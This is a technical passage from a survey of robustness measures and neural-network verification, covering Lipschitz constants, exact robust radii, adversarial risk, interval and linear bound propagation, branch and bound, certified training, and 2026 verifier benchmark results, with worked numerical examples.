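The Lipschitz constant is submultiplicative under composition, but the worst-case change at a fixed ε is not. Let f(x) = 2x and g(y) = ReLU(y − 1), and take x = 0 and ε = 1. The worst-case change of f is 2 and that of g is 0, so their product is 0, but the composition ReLU(2x − 1) rises to 1 at x = 1. The product rule fails because f can move the input of g by 2, while the worst-case change of g allows only moves of up to 1. A correct rule uses the worst-case change of f as the radius for g. Over a radius of 2, the worst-case change of g is 1, which equals the worst-case change of the composition.

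For a linear score such as 3x₁ − 4x₂, both quantities follow from the gradient (3, −4). The worst-case change is 7ε if the ℓ∞ norm limits the perturbation, 5ε for ℓ2 and 4ε for ℓ1, so the Lipschitz constants are 7, 5 and 4. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that, in general, a limit on the ℓp norm of the perturbation requires measuring the gradient in the ℓp′ norm, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The exact Lipschitz constant has good formal properties, but they also note that computing it for a ReLU network is NP-hard.

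Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, extended the idea to a whole dataset to find out which input variables a model depends on. They shift one variable by a separate amount at each data point, then measure the list of shifts with an ℓp norm and the list of output changes with an ℓq norm. The sensitivity is the largest ratio of the output norm to the shift norm, in the limit as the shifts shrink to zero.

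For smooth functions they derive explicit formulas. If p ≤ q and the model has one output, the sensitivity is the largest absolute derivative at any data point. If p > q, it combines the derivatives dᵢ at all the points:

(Σ |dᵢ|^α)^(1/α), with α = pq/(p − q).

Suppose the derivatives at three data points are 3, −4 and 0, and q = 1. The sensitivity is 4 for p = 1, 5 for p = 2 and 7 as p tends to infinity. These are the same constants as for the linear score, because the shifts at the separate points act like the coordinates of a single input.

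This sensitivity is a norm on the list of derivatives but only a seminorm on functions, although Pizarroso and colleagues describe it simply as a norm. It satisfies subadditivity and scaling because differentiation is linear, but it is 0 for every constant function and for any other function whose derivative vanishes at the data points. Because it uses only the derivatives at those points, it also cannot serve as a certificate. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has derivative 0 at a data point x = 0, but its output changes by 1 when the input moves to 2.

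### Enlarging the radius

Subadditivity in the function is different from subadditivity in ε. Subadditivity in ε would let someone extend a bound proved for small perturbations to large ones. Whether this extension works depends on whether the measure covers every input or just one.

The global modulus of continuity, ω(ε), is the largest change in the output between any two inputs at most ε apart. If the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, then

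ω(s + t) ≤ ω(s) + ω(t).

For the proof, take two inputs x and y at most s + t apart. The segment between them contains a point z within s of x and within t of y. The output changes by at most ω(s) from x to z and by at most ω(t) from z to y, so by the triangle inequality it changes by at most ω(s) + ω(t) from x to y. Therefore, if no input change of size 0.1 alters the output by more than 0.2 anywhere in the domain, no input change of size 1 alters it by more than 2.

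Without convexity the point z may not exist. Digital images usually store each pixel as a multiple of 1/255, so two different images cannot be closer than 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. On this grid ω(1/510) is 0 for every network, while ω(1/255) is positive for any network whose output changes when a single pixel changes by 1/255. For those networks, ω(1/255) is therefore greater than 2ω(1/510).

The worst-case change at one input need not be subadditive in ε, even on a convex domain. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 0, the change is 0 when ε = 1 but 1 when ε = 2. The proof for ω fails because its second step starts from x = 1, where the function begins to rise, rather than from x = 0. To bound the change over a radius of s + t, one must add the worst-case change over s at the original input to the largest worst-case change over t at any input within s of it. A certificate for one image at one radius therefore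 gives no bound at a larger radius without some information about the network farther out.

### The exact robust radius

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, write the exact robust radius of a classifier F as

ρ(x) = inf {‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x)},

where "inf" allows for a minimum that is approached but not reached. One can also obtain the radius from the worst-case loss. Let the loss be the negative of the network's smallest margin, and let M_ε be the largest loss within ε of x. The decision holds as long as M_ε is negative, so ρ(x) is the value of ε at which M_ε first reaches zero, if a tie counts as a different classification. Each property of the worst-case loss then has a consequence for the radius.

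Because M never falls when the perturbation set grows, allowing the adversary more kinds of change cannot increase the radius. Suppose a two-input network has margin 10 + 3x₁ − 4x₂, the original input is (0, 0), and distances are measured in the ℓ2 norm. An adversary who can change only x₁ must change it by 10/3, or about 3.3, to reach a tie, and one who can change only x₂ must change it by 2.5. If the adversary may change either input but not both, the radius is the smaller of these, 2.5. If the adversary may change both at once, the radius falls to 10/5 = 2.

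Translation equivariance has no simple counterpart for the radius, because the effect of lowering the margin by a constant depends on how steep the margin is. Lowering the margin by 0.5 at every input reduces the radius at x = 0 from 1 to 0.5 if the margin is 1 − |x|, but only from 1 to 0.95 if it is 10 − 10|x|.

If two networks predict the same class at x, adding their scores gives a network whose radius at x is at least the smaller of their two radii. This follows from subadditivity of the loss, because the combined network's worst-case loss is negative whenever both individual worst-case losses are. The radius is not subadditive. The margins 1 − x and 1 + x each have radius 1 at x = 0, but their sum is 2 at every input, so the combined network never changes its decision.

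Positive homogeneity of the loss makes the radius homogeneous of degree 0 in the scores, because multiplying M_ε by a positive number cannot change its sign. Etmann and colleagues prove a formula in which this is easy to see. If the scores are affine, meaning linear plus a constant, in a ball around x that extends at least to the nearest decision boundary, the ℓ2 radius is

ρ(x) = min (margin / length of the margin's gradient),

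where the minimum runs over the competing classes. Doubling the scores doubles both the margin and its gradient. The affine region around an input is usually too small for the formula to hold exactly, so Etmann and colleagues treat the ratio as an estimate. In their ImageNet experiments it gave a fairly realistic picture of the distances that attacks found. It is not a certificate, though. For the margin 1 − ReLU(x − 1) at x = 0, the gradient is 0 and the ratio is infinite, while the exact radius is 2.

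### Why the degrees differ

The worst-case change is an amount of output, and the Lipschitz constant is an amount of output per unit of input, so both should scale with the scores. The radius is a distance between inputs, so rescaling the scores should not change it.

The two degrees also have to match. When a Lipschitz-based certificate divides the margin by the sensitivity, the scale of the scores cancels because both have degree 1. If the sensitivity had degree 0, doubling the scores would double the margin but not the sensitivity, so the certified radius would also double. For a network whose exact radius is 1, a developer could start with a correct certificate of 1 and raise it to false values of 2 and then 4 by doubling the scores twice, without changing any of the network's decisions.

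The argument does not apply to outputs with a fixed unit, such as a drug dose. If the dose must stay within 1 mg of its original value, doubling the function can shrink the radius but never enlarge it.

### Scaling the input

Scaling the input differs from scaling the scores. For a linear two-class network with weight vector z and no bias, Etmann and colleagues give the radius as ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖, where ⟨x, z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Doubling x doubles the radius, but doubling z leaves it unchanged.

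The same holds for ReLU networks without biases. Etmann and colleagues note that most feed-forward networks of this kind satisfy f(ax) = af(x) for every a > 0, because scaling the input to a matrix or a ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The network therefore classifies ax as it classifies x, and ax + ae as it classifies x + e. A change e alters the decision at x exactly when ae alters it at ax, so ρ(ax) = aρ(x). For example, a bias-free ReLU network can have the margin x₁ − |x₂|, whose ℓ∞ radius is 1 at (2, 0) and 2 at (4, 0). Halving an image's brightness halves the radius without changing the predicted class, so a comparison between bright and dark images should use the radius divided by the norm of the image.

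The rule fails for networks with biases. For example, the margin 1 − |x| has a constant term of 1, and its radius falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when the input doubles from x = 0.25 to x = 0.5. Etmann and colleagues split the score of any such network into a part that comes from the input and a part that comes from the biases. At x = 0.5 the input contributes −0.5 to this margin and the bias contributes 1, and doubling x doubles only the input's contribution.

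### Costs that are not norms

So far a norm has measured the size of every perturbation, but many of the arguments need less. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, allows any "perturbation gauge" p(x, y), the cost of changing x into y, provided that p(x, x) = 0 and

p(x, z) ≤ p(x, y) + p(y, z).

This applies the triangle inequality to the cost of a perturbation, whereas the axioms for a loss require subadditivity over sums of functions. The triangle inequality is meant to stop an adversary from lowering the total cost by splitting one change into several. Squared distance violates the inequality because moving from 0 to 1 costs 1 in a single step but 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in two equal steps.

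A gauge need not be symmetric or homogeneous. For the network with margin 1 − |x|, suppose the gauge counts each unit of increase in the input as 1 and each unit of decrease as 2. At x = 0.5, the smallest failing perturbation under this gauge moves the input to x = 1 and has gauge value 0.5. At x = −0.5, it moves the input to x = −1 and has gauge value 1. The ordinary radius is 0.5 at both inputs, so it does not reflect this difference.

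Huang defines the escape energy of an input as the smallest gauge value at which an admissible path of changes reaches the decision boundary. If the gauge is a norm and every path is admissible, the escape energy is the exact robust radius. If only the paths of one attack are admissible, the escape energy may be larger than the radius, so it is not safe to report as a certificate.

When distance is measured by a norm, the triangle inequality also limits how quickly the radius can change between inputs. An adversary at x could move to another input y and then take the shortest route from y to the boundary, so ρ(x) ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ρ(y). If the radius at x is 0.8, it is at least 0.5 at every input within 0.3 of x.

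### What one number hides

Huang argues more broadly against summarising a network's robustness in a single number. For a budget δ, the vulnerable mass is the fraction of the data whose escape energy is at most δ. As an example, consider two networks tested on the same ten inputs. The first has a radius of 0.5 on every input, and the second has a radius of 0.1 on five inputs and 0.9 on the other five, so both have a mean radius of 0.5. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can defeat the first network on none of the inputs and the second on half of them. With a budget of 0.6, the adversary can defeat the first network on all of the inputs and the second still on only half. The ranking of the networks reverses between the two budgets, which neither the mean nor a test at one budget shows.

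Pizarroso and colleagues similarly point out that averaging derivatives can make a variable look unimportant even if it matters greatly in a small part of the input space. They therefore plot power means of the derivatives' absolute values, from the ordinary mean to the maximum.

Huang also studies how fast the vulnerable mass grows, and gives conditions under which raising the budget from δ to δ + t adds new vulnerable mass from each part of the data roughly in proportion to t^γ for small t. The exponent γ depends on the local geometry and is 1 in the regular case. When γ is smaller, the vulnerable mass grows much faster at first. For example, if inputs x are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and have radii of 0.5 + x², raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.51 exposes every input with |x| ≤ 0.1, which is 20% of them, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.61 exposes only about 3%.

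Bursts of this kind must be exceptional, because the vulnerable mass never falls as the budget grows, and by a theorem of Lebesgue a non-decreasing function has a finite slope at almost every point. An exponent below 1 would make the slope infinite. Huang states the growth law for almost every budget, so exponents below 1 have little role in it, but the few budgets at which they occur may be the ones that matter, such as the one at which failures first appear. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic, so finding the curve for a real network still requires computing or bounding the individual radii. The criticism applies to summaries over many inputs, not to a certificate for a single input.

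### Adversarial risk and measurability

Adversarial risk is the average, over the data, of the largest loss an adversary can cause within ε of each input. Averaging preserves inequalities, so the risk inherits monotonicity, translation equivariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity from the worst-case loss.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, found that researchers had defined this risk in several slightly different ways. Instead of taking the maximum at each input, a definition can let the adversary choose a fixed rule that sends every input to a point within ε, or a randomised rule with the same limit. It can also let the adversary replace the whole distribution of inputs with any other reachable without moving any probability farther than ε. Each of these adversaries has at least as much freedom as the one before, so the risk can't fall along the list.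 Pydi and Jog prove that all the definitions agree if the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. A loss of 1 for errors and 0 otherwise has this property if ties count as errors.

Another definition treats an input as vulnerable if its distance from the error region is at most ε. Suppose the network errs exactly when x > 0, every input in the data is −1, and ε = 1. The distance from −1 to the error region is 1, so the risk under this definition is 1. But a move of 1 only reaches x = 0, where the network is still correct, so the true risk is 0. The two risks are equal when the inputs have a probability density, because each individual point then has probability zero.

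The union rule changes when one averages over inputs. Let v(A) be the probability that an input lies within ε of an error region A. Pydi and Jog show that, in Euclidean space,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B),

which is a stronger form of subadditivity. Suppose inputs are uniform between −2 and 2, ε is 1.5, and the network errs when x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. An adversary can reach each error region from 62.5% of the inputs. The two figures add up to 125%, but the risk is 100%, because inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 can reach both regions and count only once. For a single input the value on a union is the larger of the two values. For the average, it lies somewhere between the larger one and the sum.

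The risk may also be undefined. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, usually the Borel sets, which are formed from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog prove that the set of points within ε of a Borel error region need not be Borel, in which case the probability in the formula for the risk is undefined. They report that neglecting this problem has led to incorrect proofs. One solution is to extend each probability distribution to a larger family of sets. Another, in Euclidean space, is to use Lebesgue measurable sets, which remain measurable when expanded by ε.

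This difficulty never arises when the error region is open or closed. The margins of a ReLU network are continuous, so the inputs at which some margin is zero or negative form a closed set. The adversarial risk of any particular ReLU network is therefore well defined, but measurability still matters for theorems about optimizing over all possible classifiers.

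## Certificates that bound the output over a region

The exact worst-case quantities have most of the desirable properties, but computing them for a large network takes too long. Many certificates therefore replace the set of the network's possible outputs over a perturbation set with a larger set that is easier to compute. If every margin is positive throughout the larger set, the decision holds. Such a certificate is sound but can lack other properties of the exact quantity. Even monotonicity, which the crudest method satisfies, fails for a popular method that is usually more precise.

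### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive. Given the on/off state of every neuron, finding a violating input with those states is a linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly, so a claimed violation is easy to check and the problem is in NP. Finding the right states is harder, because 50 neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ on/off patterns, about 10¹⁵.

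No known method avoids this search in general, because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A clause looks like "A or not B or C". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In the encoding, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the example clause, the neuron ReLU(B − A − C) equals 1 when A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and equals 0 for the other seven. One output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so at true/false inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over the inputs, which is zero if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is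 a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT fast.

The annual verification competition includes a benchmark of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe it as 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the benchmark's designer knows which, so the benchmark also exposes verifiers that give wrong answers.

### Interval bound propagation

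The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the positive weights with the inputs' lower bounds and the negative weights with their upper bounds; the upper bound does the reverse. Applying ReLU to both bounds then gives the range after the activation.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give a small network on which one can compare methods by hand. It has two hidden layers and no biases:

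a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

p = 4a − 2b, q = 2a + b

output = −2 ReLU(p) + ReLU(q).

The inputs lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 2 from (0, 1), so x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3. The interval bounds are 0 to 7 for a and 0 to 18 for b, then −36 to 28 for p and 0 to 32 for q, and finally −56 to 32 for the output. The true range, computed with an exact solver, is −33 to about 18.9. The interval bound is loose because it doesn't account for the inputs that the neurons share. An output of −56 would require a to be 7 in the formula for p and 0 in the formula for q.

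The same loss occurs in the one-input network with margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = 0, intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 2ε on the margin and a certified radius of 0.5, half the exact one. Different weights would not fix this, because no ReLU network computing 1 − |x| has exact interval bounds on every input range. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof of this for |x|. The result extends to 1 − |x| because subtracting the output of an exact network for 1 − |x| from 1 would give an exact network for |x|.

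### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron between two linear functions instead of two numbers. Two groups developed it under the names CROWN and DeepPoly, and the methods are mathematically identical. Suppose a neuron receives a value z between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active and outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it always outputs 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

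αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound is the straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the range. The lower bound is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. The standard choice of α minimises the area between the two lines, so α is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise.

To bound the output from below, the method starts with the formula for the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line, until the formula contains only the inputs. The formula is then linear, so its smallest value over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The method also handles ℓ2 balls, but it still uses boxes for the ranges inside the network, and boxes fit an ℓ2 ball poorly. SDP-CROWN addresses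 this problem.

In the one-input network, both hidden neurons have inputs between −ε and ε and a coefficient of −1. Their upper lines are (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2. The x terms cancel when the lines are added, leaving ε, so the margin is at least 1 − ε. Linear bounds therefore certify every change smaller than 1, and the certified radius equals the exact radius.

They can also do worse than intervals. One example is the network of Marzari and colleagues, with the hidden neurons' ranges taken from the interval calculation. The neuron with input q is always active, and replacing ReLU(p) with its upper line gives a lower bound on the output of −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5. The neuron b has a positive coefficient and an input between −10 and 18, so the area rule picks slope 1. The final bound is −66, compared with −56 from intervals and −42 if the rule had picked slope 0.

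α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound is sound even if the search stops early. In this network, the best slope for b is about 0.08, which gives a bound of −40.7. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that the optimisation problem is not convex in general, so gradient ascent may miss the best slopes. They also found that the algorithm leaves some choices to implementers. On competition benchmarks, their program gave bounds as tight as or tighter than those of the leading implementation of the same algorithm. α-CROWN therefore does not define a unique bound for a network.

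The output bound depends heavily on the hidden ranges, because l and u determine the upper line. Running the backward calculation from each unstable hidden neuron too can tighten these ranges, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the depth. In the example, this lowers the top of p's range from 28 to 24.5 and raises the bound on the output from −40.7 to −36.75. Marzari and colleagues instead estimate the hidden ranges from random samples. This increased the tolerated perturbation by up to 3.62 times compared with worst-case methods, but the result holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%, and is not a proof.

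### Linear programming and the single-neuron limit

An unstable neuron's output is at least 0 and also at least z, so a lower bound with one slope loses information. Linear programming uses both lower lines and the upper one, which together enclose a triangle for each neuron. A solver then minimises the margin over all the triangles at once. With the interval ranges, the linear program for the example also gives −40.7, so the optimised slope had already reached the best value available.

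The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU over its input range. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, including intervals, CROWN and several methods that solve a dual problem, cannot give tighter bounds than the corresponding linear program. A dual problem replaces the minimisation with a maximisation in which every trial value is a valid lower bound. The paper also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, before any relaxation, gives the same value as the linear program for ReLU and most other common activations.

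The theorem does not show how far the limit is from the true value, so Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs for image classifiers. The resulting certified radii were only slightly larger than those from a method that needs less computation, while attacks needed perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. Attacks that miss close adversarial examples would inflate that ratio, but they cannot fully explain the gap, because it remained when Salman and colleagues compared the certified error rates with exact answers from a complete solver.

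The triangle bounds can be loose even for the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function makes the triangle bounds exact on every box. They find this surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at one corner of the box gives the exact answer.

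The limit applies to methods that relax each neuron separately. Relaxing several neurons together can give tighter bounds, as can semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation. Linear bounds are already exact for the running example with margin 1 − |x|, so the limit need not be a problem for every network.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers close the remaining gap by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one. They can cut the input region into smaller pieces or split on an unstable neuron, assuming it is active in one case and inactive in the other. A case is finished when its lower bound is positive. If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, the whole search stops with that counterexample. If neither happens, the verifier splits the case again.

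Splitting the example on the sign of p gives two cases. If p is negative, the output is ReLU(q), which is at least 0. If p is positive, the output is −6a + 5b, and linear bounds with optimised slopes give a lower bound of −36.75. Splitting this second case on the sign of 2x₁ + x₂, the input to a, tightens the bound. If 2x₁ + x₂ is negative, then a = 0 and the output is at least 0. If it is positive, then a = 2x₁ + x₂ and linear bounds give −33, the true minimum.

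Suppose the network's final bias were 35, making its smallest output 2. The lower bound would be −21 from intervals, −5.7 from the linear program with interval ranges, and −1.75 with the tightened hidden ranges. Only the second split would prove that the output stays positive.

The number of cases can double with every split, so exact verification still takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers save time mainly by computing tight bounds quickly, so that fewer cases need further splitting. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds each case's assumptions about neurons into the linear bounds and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

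### Bounds that improve when the region grows

The exact smallest margin never rises when the perturbation set grows, and neither does its interval lower bound. Suppose one box of inputs contains another. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. In the larger box, the low ends are no higher and the high ends are no lower, so the lowest value cannot be higher and, similarly, the highest value cannot be lower. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the larger box's range still contains the smaller box's range after the activation. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that the lower bound on the margin cannot rise.

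Linear bounds with the area-minimising slope can violate monotonicity. The counterexamples below are constructed, not published results. For a single neuron ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1.1, the upper end is larger in absolute value, so the slope is 1 and the lower bound is x, which falls to −1. For x between −1.2 and 1.1, the lower end is larger in absolute value, so the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. The region has grown, but the bound has improved from −1 to 0, which is the true minimum in both cases.

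Since intervals give the correct bound of 0 here, one might compute both bounds for the output and keep the better one. This need not help. Let the network be

ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 2).

The last two neurons are always active and cancel, so the function has not changed. Linear bounds still give −1 on the smaller region and 0 on the larger. Interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately, which gives 0 + 1 − 3.1 = −2.1 on the smaller region and −2.3 on the larger. The better of the two bounds is therefore still −1 on the smaller region and 0 on the larger. The example also shows that interval bounds lack representation invariance, because adding two neurons that leave the function unchanged lowered the bound by more than 2.

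The failure can also occur when the regions are balls around a fixed input, which these are not. Let the margin be ReLU(h(x)) + 0.5, where h(x) = x + 0.05 − ReLU(−x − 1), and consider balls of radius ε around x = 0. For ε = 1, the inner ReLU is never active and h ranges from −0.95 to 1.05. The method uses slope 1 and the lower bound on the margin is −0.45, so it does not certify radius 1. For ε = 1.2, the inner ReLU can become active and h ranges from −1.35 to 1.25. The method now uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 0.5, so it certifies radius 1.2.

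Both bounds are sound, and a proof for ε = 1.2 also covers ε = 1. But a bisection search for the largest certified radius relies on monotonicity. If it tries ε = 1 first and fails, it then tries only smaller values and ends at about 0.55.

Branch and bound also relies on this property, because splitting a region should never make the bound worse. Splitting the range from −1.2 to 1.1 at −1 leaves a piece from −1 to 1.1, where the lower bound for ReLU(x) drops from 0 to −1. A verifier can avoid this by using the original region's bound for any piece whose own bound is worse.

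The linear program is monotone if the hidden ranges are. If shrinking the input region gives every neuron a range inside its old one, then each new triangle also lies inside the old one, because it is the smallest convex set containing a shorter piece of the same curve. The smaller region therefore allows only combinations of values that the larger one already allowed, so the minimum cannot be lower. Hidden ranges computed with intervals or by solving linear programs layer by layer satisfy the condition, but ranges from CROWN with the area rule may not.

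With perfectly optimised slopes, α-CROWN would give 0 for ReLU(x) on both ranges. In larger networks, the gradient search may miss the best slopes by a different amount for each region, so monotonicity is not guaranteed. LeCates and Wu say their program's hidden bounds improve monotonically during optimisation, but they are comparing successive steps on the same region.

### Jumps in the bound and their effect on training

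The switch between slopes also makes the bound discontinuous in the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where only the weight w varies. When w is zero or slightly negative, the linear lower bound is 1, which is exact. As soon as w is positive, the slope changes from 0 to 1 and the bound drops to w, close to 0. The exact minimum is continuous in w, staying at 1 until w reaches 1 and then rising steadily.

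This matters for certified training, which adjusts a network's weights to improve the certified bound. Networks trained with loose interval bounds often end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tight linear bounds, even though tighter bounds should make training easier by penalising the network less for violations that cannot occur. Earlier researchers attributed this "paradox of certified training" to the loss functions that tight bounds produce, which have jumps and many poor local minima that hinder gradient descent.

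Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation by smoothing the loss. They minimised its average over random Gaussian changes to the weights, which has no jumps. In one comparison, training with ordinary gradients gave a certified accuracy of 91.23% for intervals and 90.04% for DeepPoly. With a smoothed gradient, intervals fell to 90.46% and DeepPoly rose to 91.88%. The differences are small, but the order reversed as the explanation predicts. The amount of smoothing must suit the problem, because too little leaves the poor minima in place and too much can erase or displace the good ones.

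### What verifiers can do in 2026

In the July 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN won, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it combines most of the techniques described above. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It finished ninth, ahead of several tools that do split, but the ranking adds up scores over all benchmarks, and some of those tools entered only about half of the benchmarks.

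Exact verification is slow even for networks trained to be easy to certify. For a benchmark in the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image-classification queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. Timeouts make it harder to compare networks. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset with ε = 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of queries unresolved, and a wider one had 60.28% with 14.33% unresolved. If every unresolved image were robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

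Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows that a verifier's success can depend on how the network is written. It rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. For example, an always-active neuron with a value z between 1 and 3 computes the same thing as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), where both neurons are unstable. The function and its exact robust radius stay the same, but the verifier has more neurons to relax or split. A complete verifier would still reach the same answer eventually, so the lack of representation invariance appears as extra timeouts under a time limit.

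When a verifier times out on a network whose robustness is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the network is robust. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed 225 test cases that they could prove robust by hand and ran five verifiers on them. In one type, the neurons come in pairs such as ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). The larger of the two is always at least 0.1, but a method that bounds them separately finds only that each can be 0. PyRAT solved all 14 cases of this type, α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT 6, Marabou 2 and nnenum none.

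The ranking of the verifiers changed with the type of difficulty. On 31 cases with a perturbation radius close to the exact robust radius, NeuralSAT solved 27 and α,β-CROWN solved 19. All five verifiers solved the 50 cases in which each layer shrinks perturbations. Over the whole set, α,β-CROWN solved 193 cases and NeuralSAT solved 188, while some of the other tools did not support every type of network. A competition ranking is therefore a poor guide to which verifier will succeed on a particular network.

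Several verifiers also understated robustness by reporting violations that did not exist when the perturbation radius was 99.9% of the exact robust radius, mostly because they accept small numerical errors. In a separate test with cases known to be fragile, Troxell and colleagues found a bug that made a popular verifier declare some of them robust. The verifier's developers have since fixed it.

Earlier editions of the competition allowed some numerical tolerance and accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so the organisers could in principle have counted both a proof and a counterexample for the same query as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that produced it still earns full points, but the organisers no longer use the counterexample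 to reject another tool's proof.

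## Certificates built on Lipschitz constants

A verifier that bounds the output over a region has to start again for every input and every radius. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one hard calculation for the whole network, which bounds how fast each margin can change. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network and one division for each competing class.

### From a slope limit to a radius

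Suppose the network predicts class y at input x. Let mⱼ be the margin over competing class j, and let Lⱼ be the Lipschitz constant of that margin, in the norm that measures perturbations. For every change δ of norm at most ε,

mⱼ(x + δ) ≥ mⱼ(x) − Lⱼ‖δ‖ ≥ mⱼ(x) − Lⱼε.

If the margin mⱼ(x) exceeds Lⱼε for every competing class j, where Lⱼ is the margin's Lipschitz constant, all the margins stay positive and the decision holds. The certified radius is therefore the smallest of the ratios mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ, and every change smaller than that is safe. An upper bound on Lⱼ is enough, because a larger value can shrink the radius but keeps the certificate sound. A class other than the runner-up can set the radius. For example, if the margins over two competitors are 2 and 3 and the constants are 1 and 6, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the competitor with the lower score limits the radius.

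The check is monotone in ε because the margin and the constant Lⱼ do not depend on ε, while Lⱼε grows with it. An input that passes at one radius therefore passes at every smaller one. Linear bounds with area-minimising slopes lack this guarantee and could certify an input at radius 1.2 but fail at radius 1.

A global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest part of the function, so a steep region far from an input can reduce the radius certified there. For example, the margin 1 − |x| − 9 ReLU(|x| − 10) has an exact robust radius of 1 at x = 0, but its slope reaches 10 in magnitude beyond |x| = 10, so the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.1. Bounding the slope over the ball alone avoids this problem, but the constant then changes with ε. If the local bound comes from linear relaxations, it can also inherit their jumps.

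Many methods bound the Lipschitz constant L of the whole score vector instead of each margin. Brau and colleagues give the resulting radius as the margin over the runner-up divided by 2^(1/q)·L, where one ℓp norm measures both inputs and scores and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor 2^(1/q) is the ℓq norm of the vector with 1 for the predicted class, −1 for its competitor and 0 elsewhere, whose dot product with a change in the scores is the change in the margin. For ℓ2 the factor is √2. In the one-input network the scores are 1 and |x|, so the score vector has Lipschitz constant 1 and the certified radius at x = 0 is 1/√2, about 0.71. The margin's own constant gives the full radius of 1. The score-vector radius is smaller because the √2 allows for one score falling as fast as the other rises, while class A's score is constant in this network.

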